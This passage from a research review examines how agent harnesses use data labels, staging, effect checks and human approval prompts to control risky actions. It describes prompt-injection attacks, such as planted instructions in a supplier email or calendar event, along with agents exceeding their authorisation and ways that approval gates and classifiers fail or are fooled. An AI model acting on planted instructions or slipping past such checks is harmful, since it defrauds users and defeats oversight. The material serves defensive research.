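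Kolluri and colleagues let their agent request endorsement but not a general declassification. They reason that a person should decide about each call because whether to release private data depends on the situation.

A release is also unsafe if an attacker can choose what it contains. Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to rule this out. It requires that an attacker who can influence the system cannot affect what the system releases. The rule that allows sending from a trusted context applies a version of this requirement. If the agent has read only trusted text, no outsider has influenced the query, and any release is presumably what the user wanted. After the agent reads the supplier's email, the supplier may have influenced the query. Human approval makes the release robust only if the approver can see what is being sent. In Hossain and colleagues' scenario,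 the user approved sending report.csv to the right auditor, but the file already contained raw invoice rows because of planted text.

The looser rule presumes that every release from a trusted context is intended, which can be wrong even without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar. The appointment clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason. The looser rule would allow the email because everything the agent read came from the user. The stricter rule would stop it because the colleagues are not permitted to read the appointment.

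### The lethal trifecta as a flow rule

Under the looser rule, sending data needs approval only when the context is untrusted and contains something the recipient isn't allowed to read. Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes the same condition for a whole session, without labels on individual pieces of data. A harness could record whether the agent has read private data and whether it has read untrusted content. Once both are true, it would require approval for any call that can send data out.

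The Model Context Protocol project quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed a version of this rule in which each tool has labels such as `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`. The project also describes an attack that combined a calendar server with a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The attacker needed only to write instructions in an event's description.

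The rule is easy to implement but coarse. It treats a private file the agent is about to send the same as one it opened an hour ago and no longer needs. It also addresses only data theft, and an attacker who wants the company to pay a different account doesn't need to receive anything secret.

Doshi and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme for MCP. Tools would have to declare their capabilities (such as read-only or execute), the confidentiality of their data and how far to trust their output. Unlike today's hints, these labels would be compulsory, and some could have the value "unsure". A policy engine outside the agent would then handle each flow in one of four ways:

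- It blocks flows that are never acceptable, such as private data going into an email.
- It requires some flows, such as an email to every attendee after a meeting moves.
- It allows safe flows without asking, such as the first email to each attendee.
- It asks the user about uncertain or high-stakes flows, such as an email that may need to mention something private.

Doshi and colleagues modeled the scheme in Alloy, a tool that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the policies were absent, but found none when they were applied. Useful sequences, such as moving a meeting and notifying people, remained possible. This supports the logic of the rules, but the researchers had not yet built the policy engine. The scheme also needs accurate labels, and making labels compulsory does not make it harder for a provider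 to mislabel a tool. Doshi and colleagues suggest restricting agents to trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels.

### When labels only rise

In the basic planning loop, the history's label never falls. One web page makes the rest of the session untrusted, and one confidential file makes it secret, even if the agent's next call has nothing to do with either. Security researchers call this label creep. Denning described several early systems in which a process's label could only rise. An agent is harder to manage because any text in its context might influence any later call. Eventually almost every call needs approval, so the labels do little to reduce the number of approvals the user has to give.

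Starting a new session for each task resets the label, but the agent loses what it learned. FIDES's variables keep untrusted text out of the context, which works best when the agent can plan its steps without reading that text. Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, instead removes text that the next step doesn't need. Before each step, a screener picks out the relevant parts of the history. The harness combines their labels, hides everything whose label is more restrictive than the combined one, and then queries the model. If the resulting call breaks the policy, the user has to confirm it.

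A mistake by the screener may cause an unnecessary prompt or leave the agent without information it needs, but it shouldn't leak data, because the model never receives the hidden text. Zhong and colleagues built one screener from a second language model and another that estimates relevance from attention scores, which measure how strongly a model's output depends on each part of its input.

A language-model screener and an attention screener were tested on 37 tasks in online shopping, payments and flight booking. An agent that asked for approval of every call asked unnecessarily in 11 tasks. The language-model screener reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6, but each failed to ask in 4 tasks where a person should have decided. With so few tasks, the difference between the two screeners means little. In a separate set of banking tasks, screening roughly doubled both the running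 time and the cost.

Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals on a larger set of tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but also tells the model about the labels and policies so it can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model must say why it needs to and which calls it will make next. It then either asks the user to endorse the variable's text or accepts an untrusted context. The results below are for AgentDojo with the model o3-mini.

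| Agent | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and asks only when a call breaks the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels alone eliminated a third of the approvals, and hiding untrusted text eliminated many of the rest. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). These totals exclude approvals in tasks the agents failed to complete. They count the prompts a program would have shown, assuming a person would approve each one, so they measure how often people would be interrupted, not how well they would judge the requests.

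### Labels for shell commands

FIDES needs to know what a tool does before it runs, which is impossible for most shell commands. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, extended labels to the shell by watching what each command reads while it runs. The command's label is

ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files read) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted).

A command that downloads a script from an unknown site and runs it therefore becomes untrusted before it receives any of the script. Flowsh checks the command's label before it lets a network request out or makes a file change permanent. It treats every request as sending data, even one that only fetches a page. Flowsh also saves labels with files, so a file written from untrusted data is still untrusted when a later session opens it. A memory note kept in such a file would keep its label too.

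Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with other designs on 17 office and coding tasks of their own and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents do in the shell. GPT-6.2 Sol attempted each task three times. Any action that a design couldn't guarantee was safe had to go to a simulated approver, which always made the right decision.

| Design | Approvals per completed task, own tasks | Own tasks completed | Approvals per completed task, Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench completed |
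|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 6.7 | 96.1% | 9.7 | 77.5% |
| Typical sandbox | 5.7 | 76.5% | 10.0 | 64.4% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 1.8 | 60.8% | 9.4 | 67.8% |
| Flowsh | 1.2 | 88.2% | 0.4 | 67.8% |

Labels may save few approvals if they are too coarse. The design in the third row treated all shell output as secret and untrusted and asked about every command. On Terminal-Bench, it needed almost as many approvals as having no restrictions.

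The drop from 9.7 to 0.4 probably overstates what a company would gain, because Kim and colleagues labelled Terminal-Bench's own files as trusted and public, leaving few secrets to protect. In their own tasks, which are more informative, Flowsh asked for no approvals in completed tasks that involved only trusted data or only public data. All its requests came from tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, at about 2.5 per completed task. The agent completed 21 of 27 attempts at those tasks with the simulated approver, but only 6 of 27 with no approver. These are the tasks that the lethal trifecta describes, and they include much ordinary office work, such as answering an outsider's email using internal documents.

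In the attack tests, Kim and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model produces after reading the planted text. The attack reached the model in 45 runs. In 39 of them, Flowsh's first approval request was for the attack, so the approver hadn't already dismissed a series of harmless prompts. No attack succeeded, but that result depends on the approver never making a mistake.

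Flowsh still raises labels more than necessary. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and gives everything a command writes the same label. If a command writes a harmless file and then reads a confidential one, Flowsh labels both the first file and the command's output confidential. By default, it also gives everything from one server the same label, although a site such as GitHub hosts both a company's code and comments by strangers. More precise labels would require tracking data inside each program, or relying on the server to label its own responses.

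## Can effects be inspected, held back or undone before a person decides?

Flowsh holds back a command's file changes until their labels pass a check. A harness can also show the changes to whoever decides whether to approve them, so the decision depends on what the command did rather than on a prediction from its name, label or type.

A database transaction either commits, which makes all its changes permanent, or aborts, which leaves none of them. Gray (1981) divided the actions in a transaction into three kinds. An abort can ignore "unprotected" actions, such as work on a temporary file, and must undo "protected" ones, such as a change to an account balance. "Real" actions, such as a cash machine handing out money, don't fit this scheme because nobody can undo them.

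### Staging, dry runs, holds and compensation

A harness has four main ways to keep an action from becoming final too early, or to repair it afterwards:

- Staging keeps a change where nobody else can see it until someone releases it. Some email programs do this when they wait 30 seconds before sending a message, so that the writer can still cancel.
- A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. A price quote is a dry run of a purchase.
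- A hold reserves something for a limited time and lapses unless someone confirms it. An airline may keep a seat at the quoted price until midnight, for example.
- Compensation is a second action meant to cancel the first, such as a refund for a mistaken charge.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) made compensation a standard technique. It proposed splitting long transactions, which were blocking other users of a database, into short transactions that commit separately. If a later one fails, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what the earlier ones did.

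*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared holding an email until a workflow finishes (staging) with trying to undo its effects after sending (compensation). In each of 500 trials, a fault such as a timeout occurred before the workflow finished, so its confirmation email should not have gone out. Staging stopped all 500 emails, while compensation let 400 out because no later action can unsend an email. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email so that the harness would not hold it, 300 went out. Staging therefore depends on correctly labelling which actions to hold.

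A harness can also hold back the effects of a whole task. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' *Cordon* (2026), the harness puts file changes in a private copy and messages in an outbox, then checks them together before releasing any. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain an access key, summarise them, and write to colleagues on Slack. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may contain the key. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its tests before they had lasting effects, compared with 14 for the researchers' own versions of existing defences.

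### Running a command before approving it

*Shall We Approve?* applies staging to shell commands with a system called Caper. Its opening example is the command `make clean && make`, which removes old build files and recompiles a project. A file in the project defines what `clean` deletes. In one project, `clean` deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which of these will happen.

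Caper handles each command in five steps:

1. The harness takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment without network access in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens, but doesn't yet give the agent the output.
3. It condenses the record into an effects report, which lists lasting file changes, attempted network connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys.
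4. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request and the conversation so far.
5. If the model allows the command, the harness keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way.

An allowed command runs only once, so the state the harness keeps is the one the approver assessed.

The researchers used two sets of tests. SABER has 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a mistake.

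Caper was compared with six existing systems. Five of them, including Claude Code's auto mode, judge the text of a command or conversation. The sixth, YoloFS (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026), stages file changes, shows them to the agent after each command, and has the user review the remaining changes at the end of the session.

| | SABER tasks harmed | SABER tasks completed safely | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
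|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Four text-based checkers | 15.0–18.8% | 44.7–53.1% | 62.7–94.1% | 2.0–18.6% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

On SABER, Caper prevented about two-thirds of the harm, but the agent also completed fewer tasks safely than with no approval. The 1.0% of twins blocked therefore understates how much legitimate work Caper can disrupt. In the fairest comparison with auto mode, Caper replaced only the classifier, and the rest of Claude Code was unchanged. On YoloFS-Ext, 6.9% of tasks then ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under the classifier. The improvement on SABER was smaller, with 10.0% of tasks harmed instead of 14.8%.

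Predicting the effects was not a good substitute for observing them. When a model predicted them from the command and the files it referred to, harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9%, lower than with Caper. But the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because a prediction left the effects uncertain.

With YoloFS, the agent that proposed a command also had to notice any damage it caused. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. The comparison apparently left out the user's final review, so the results may understate how well YoloFS works as a whole.

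Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without an effects report. The container added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

### Comparing the result with what someone approved

Caper's approver decides whether the observed effects suit the request. EffectMatch, a system from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, instead starts from an exact list of permitted changes. In their example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid. The database also contains a trigger, code that runs automatically when data changes, and this one adds a notification. If A is the set of approved changes and E the set of actual ones, then

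A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid},

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification about invoice 4711}.

Both sets record how many times each change occurs, so two identical payments don't match an approval for one. EffectMatch then works as follows:

1. The application, not the agent, supplies A. The approval is valid for one execution and lapses if the relevant facts change, for instance if the company blocklists the supplier.
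2. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the operation could make a lasting change. If it finds an unknown route, it doesn't run the operation.
3. It runs the operation inside a database transaction, which it keeps open while it collects every change, including those made by triggers.
4. If E = A, it commits. If they differ, or it can't be sure that E is complete, it undoes everything.
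5. It saves the verdict, so that later steps don't continue merely because the database reported success.

For 12 shopping, travel and customer support tasks, the researchers worked out the correct result in advance from the request and the business rules. EffectMatch saved the changes from all 36 correct runs and rejected those from all 117 runs with a wrong result. A simpler system, which discarded changes only when a tool reported an error, accepted all 117. A larger test on 206 tasks compared each run with the result of an earlier correct run. EffectMatch saved the changes from all 618 correct runs, while the simpler system rejected 21 of them because a tool had reported an error, even though the agent had recovered from it.

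These results show that the comparison works, but EffectMatch was given the right answer beforehand. In practice, someone has to list every permitted change, which is much harder than approving a payment. An application can generate this list automatically when fixed rules determine the result, such as the refund for a cancelled order.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well an approver can do without seeing a call's result. They built 38 pairs of calls in which everything known before execution was identical, but one call had a hidden harmful effect. A consistent approver must treat both calls in a pair alike, so if it allows x harmless calls, it also allows the x harmful calls paired with them and can stop at most 38 − x. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 harmless calls and stopped 30 harmful ones, matching this limit. Comparing results after execution distinguished the two calls in all 38 pairs.

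On 18 tasks, EffectMatch typically took 4.35 times as long as direct execution, but this added only about a millisecond. Checking the routes out of a database lengthened one operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Both delays are far shorter than a call to a language model.

In the disputed invoice case, EffectMatch would catch the new bank account if A came from a verified list of suppliers. If the application filled in A from the agent's memory note, the fraudulent payment would match A.

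### Eight ways a workflow can fail

Trofimov and Novikov, who also ran the census of tool annotations, describe failures that occur even when every tool works correctly. In one example, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900 euro flight and a 700 euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

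A person approving each booking separately could easily have made the same mistake, since each price was within the budget. Quotes for both bookings would have revealed the problem before the agent bought anything. Temporary holds would also have worked, because the agent could have added up the prices and let the holds lapse. If neither had been available, the agent could have booked the refundable hotel first and then checked whether the flight fitted into the remaining 800 euros.

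The trip is an instance of the fourth of eight anomalies in their catalogue, which they group by cause.

| Cause | Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The harness doesn't know whether an action happened | Duplicated effect | It pays an invoice again after losing the first confirmation |
| | Missing effect | It assumes that a payment succeeded, but no money moved |
| | Orphaned compensation | It requests a refund for a payment that never happened |
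| The workflow acts before its outcome is settled | Uncompensated residue | A cancelled trip leaves a non-refundable ticket |
| | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before a manager rejects the hire |
| | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels |
| The action meets someone else's | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same document |
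| | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the company withdraws it |

The first three anomalies correspond to a harness retrying, assuming success or compensating after a timeout. Each response is wrong in some cases. Waiting is safe, but it leaves the task unfinished unless the tool can report what happened or recognise a repeated request.

In the phantom case, the compensation works, but its effect is limited. Suppose a company offers to buy 500 chairs and withdraws the offer the next day. The supplier may already have bought the wood. The harness didn't make that purchase and can't reverse it. It could only have prevented the purchase by holding back the offer before the supplier saw it.

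### Could reversibility replace the boundary?

A rule could let agents freely take any action that someone can undo, whether internal or external. This rule would at least stop an assistant from deleting every file on the user's desktop.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for this purpose:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act freely |
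| R1 | Restoring the earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act without authorisation |

For R1, someone must have recorded the earlier state, the agent must already have permission to restore it, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The last condition makes the rule depend on observers, which it was meant to avoid. A change the agent could undo at nine o'clock may be irreversible by ten if an outsider has seen it in the meantime, and a label on the tool can't record whether that has happened.

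Even a successful undo can destroy someone else's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the old copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases. Merging the two versions saved the colleague's work when the edits were in different paragraphs, but edits to the same line needed a separate decision. Recovery can also depend on details that aren't in a tool's name. After the agent closed a browser tab, reopening it restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

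Classifying by reversibility didn't reduce interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. Their gate, which classifies actions by reversibility, would have paused 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Their gate would also have paused in all 29 attacks where they could identify the relevant action, while the read/write rule would have paused in 18. But all 11 extra cases came from treating a web request as a possible leak after the agent had read data, and the advantage disappeared when they treated web requests as ordinary reads. The improvement therefore came from considering who could observe the request.

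A strict rule can also prevent useful work. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each action a score by searching for a sequence of steps that would undo it. If π is the sequence and φ(u) scores how well step u restores the earlier state, then

φ(π) = min φ(u) over all steps u in π,

so one irreversible step reduces the whole score to zero. The gate blocked any action that scored below 0.8. It improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work. In a simulated shop, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, but they suggest a high cost when customers want things that nobody can easily undo.

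Whether an action can be undone already affects how often models act without asking. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of situations meant to differ in one respect, such as whether an agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. When the action was irreversible, the rate at which models chose to act without asking fell by 17 to 63 percentage points. Making the result visible to other people had much less effect, ranging from a 17-point fall to a 2-point rise. There were only 12 pairs for each feature, and some of the reversibility pairs also changed something else. Still, an agent left to its own judgement may well ask before permanently deleting a file but share it with the wrong people without asking.

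### Repeating, undoing and noticing

Reversibility, idempotence and visibility are separate properties. An action is reversible if a second action can restore the original stored state, idempotent if repeating it has no further effect on that state, and visible if anyone outside the boundary can notice it.

| Action | Idempotent? | Reversible? | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a private record as paid, after saving its old status | Yes | Yes | No |
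| Permanently delete a private file | Yes | No | No |
| Add 10 to a private running total | No | Yes | No |
| Place a free hold on a hotel room | No | Yes, by agreement | Yes |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes |

Idempotence can make an action harder to undo. If an action f is idempotent and changes the state s, then running f on s or on f(s) gives the same result. Nobody can tell from that result alone which state came before, so undoing the action requires a saved copy of the old state.

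Making an action safe to retry doesn't make the action itself safe, though developers sometimes assume it does. Cloudflare's *Actions*, a toolkit for building agents, has separate settings for idempotency keys and human approval. An idempotency key can stop a retry from charging a customer twice, but it doesn't refund the first payment or show that the customer agreed to it.

### Where isolation fails

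A harness can take a snapshot of its own container but not of a service it doesn't control, such as a bank. For such services, EffectMatch can restrict the request beforehand and check the result afterwards. In tests on GitHub, it detected all 40 altered titles and stopped the next step, but the altered titles stayed on GitHub. Trofimov and Novikov add that a harness can't guarantee that either both or neither of two irreversible actions at different services will happen, because it has to release one first and the other may then fail. Only the services can prevent this, by letting the harness prepare both actions before it confirms either.

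Even where recovery is possible, developers often haven't built it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

A trial run also misses effects that occur later. Caper's report covers only one execution, so a program can look harmless if it waits for a certain date or detects that it is in a test container. The note about the supplier's new bank account can also look harmless.

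Some actions are useful only because of how another person responds. Suppose the user now wants to settle the disputed invoice for half of the 48,000 euros. The agent can stage the offer, and a person can check its wording, but neither can know whether the supplier will accept until the supplier reads it. Testing it on a simulated supplier would show only how the simulation responds. The company could make the offer subject to final confirmation. If it then withdrew, it would owe nothing under the offer, but the supplier would still know that the company had considered paying 24,000 euros.

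## Do people catch harmful actions when they are asked?

Asking a person to approve a harmful action prevents the harm only if they notice the problem and refuse. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they receive (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In March, it had reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

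*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found a similar pattern in 290 reports of agents damaging files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting a task. This shows that people read some of what they are asked to approve, but it doesn't measure how well they detect harm. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer another database or want a smaller change. Plans are also written in ordinary language, and changing course is easy before work starts.

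### The test with planted commands

To measure detection directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who were told they were joining a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and they worked in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

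Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. The company published five of the numbers below, and the other four follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have helped very little. If the testers had reviewed only what the classifier let through, they would have stopped 6 of 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the classifier blocked.

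Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

Another limit of the study is that Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want users in auto mode. The testers also had nothing at stake, and a developer whose company's database was at risk might well read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more alert than usual. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything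 would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Researchers who don't sell agents have found similarly low detection. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do simulated jobs, such as screening CVs and managing email, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% of the participants noticed. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

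### Recognising danger and recognising consent

The planted commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier version of the classifier did somewhat worse on actions that agents had attempted in real work. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that this version missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

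In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action.

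*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* suggests why consent is hard for a classifier to judge. The study ran three coding agents on 128 maintenance tasks with incomplete instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't say whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. Claude Code's permission checker approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions its agent proposed (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%).

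Of these 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. Adding one sentence that stated the rule cut the miss rates to between 8% and 26% and also reduced unnecessary blocks. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rule stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The benchmark was designed to be ambiguous and the added sentences came from its answer key, so real users would probably gain less.

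The missing rule is something the user may know and the classifier can't. A person can therefore have an advantage over a classifier, provided that the prompt shows the relevant fact, such as who owns the files. (Attackers are a separate problem. None of 720 planted attacks got through in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, but outside researchers have since got harmful actions past the classifier, as Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports.)

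Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people use this advantage. Yan had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Seven of them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's requests. The prompts described each action in plain language.

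People who had to approve all 18 actions stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the testers did in Anthropic's study. The plain language and the short session, in which more than a third of the actions were out of scope, probably helped. But Yan's standard for overreach was debatable. In this group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of the help.

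For a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the overreach. Comparisons with this third group are less reliable than the others because Yan assigned some late recruits only to it.

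### Organising approval by consequence

Even an attentive user can't judge a request if the reason to refuse it arose several steps earlier. In Hossain and colleagues' scenario, for example, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file named report.csv, which contained raw invoice rows.

Hossain and colleagues built an approval prompt for these cumulative violations. A monitor outside the agent records each tool call and tracks where every file came from. If the agent writes a file z′ using the inputs z₁, …, zₖ, the file's recorded ancestry L(z′) includes the ancestry of all of them:

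L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states the combined effect. In the example, the user reads that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. The prompt doesn't identify this as a violation, so the user still has to decide whether it is one.

The researchers compared four interfaces with 80 volunteers, 20 per interface. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

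| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

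Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts by consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. There is slightly better evidence that organising the facts this way saved about five seconds per decision. Decisions took at least twice as long with either detailed interface as with the short description, and participants found the detailed interfaces much more demanding.

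The new prompt didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. In those cases, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. The invoice fraud also involves such a chain, and because it spans two sessions, the monitor would have to keep its records from one session to the next.

A summary can also mislead. In a separate test of 120 violations, the monitor missed 7 and was inconclusive on 6. If it misses the link between the raw rows and report.csv, the prompt will describe an ordinary file transfer. The reviewer may trust that description more than a bare request because it seems to come from a thorough check. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested how people respond to wrong summaries. They recommend linking each statement in a summary to the recorded events behind it and telling the user when evidence is missing.

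There is some evidence that clearer displays can increase misplaced confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster with the new design, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. An attacker could exploit this misplaced confidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on anticipated attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

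### When more prompts catch less

The two detection rates from Anthropic's study allow a rough estimate of how many actions a gate should send to a person. The estimate needs some assumptions:

- A person stops 17% of the harmful actions among the first 50 prompts in a session and 5% of those that come later. (The study gives no rates in between.)
- Harmful actions are spread evenly among the prompts.
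- The number of prompts causes the fall in detection, rather than the time spent or the kind of person who reaches the fiftieth prompt.
- Every action that the gate doesn't ask about goes ahead.

If a gate sends n prompts in a session, and n is more than 50, the average detection rate is

d(n) = (50 × 0.17 + (n − 50) × 0.05) / n = 0.05 + 6/n.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and 10 of them are harmful. The table compares four gates. The numbers of harmful actions each gate selects are invented, but they reflect a classification that puts the most suspicious actions first.

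| Prompts | Harmful actions among them | Average detection | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 17% | 1.02 |
| 50 | 8 | 17% | 1.36 |
| 100 | 9 | 11% | 0.99 |
| 200 | 10 | 8% | 0.80 |

People stop fewer harmful actions when they are asked about every action than when they are asked about only 20, even though asking about 20 leaves out four harmful actions. The extra prompts are mostly for harmless actions, and they push the harmful ones later in the session, when people are paying less attention.

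This result depends on the quality of the classification. A gate that picked 50 actions at random would include only 2.5 harmful ones on average and stop 0.43 of them, about half as many as asking about everything. In general, for a session of N actions with N above 50, a gate that sends at most 50 prompts does better than asking about everything if it selects more than a share

s = 0.29 + 35/N

of the harmful actions. That is 47% when the agent takes 200 actions and 33% when it takes 1,000. A crude distinction between internal and external actions might reach this level where the main danger is an unwanted message, but not where it is a note in memory.

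Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed simulation, based on 125 coding actions. In it, a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests judges the next one correctly with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

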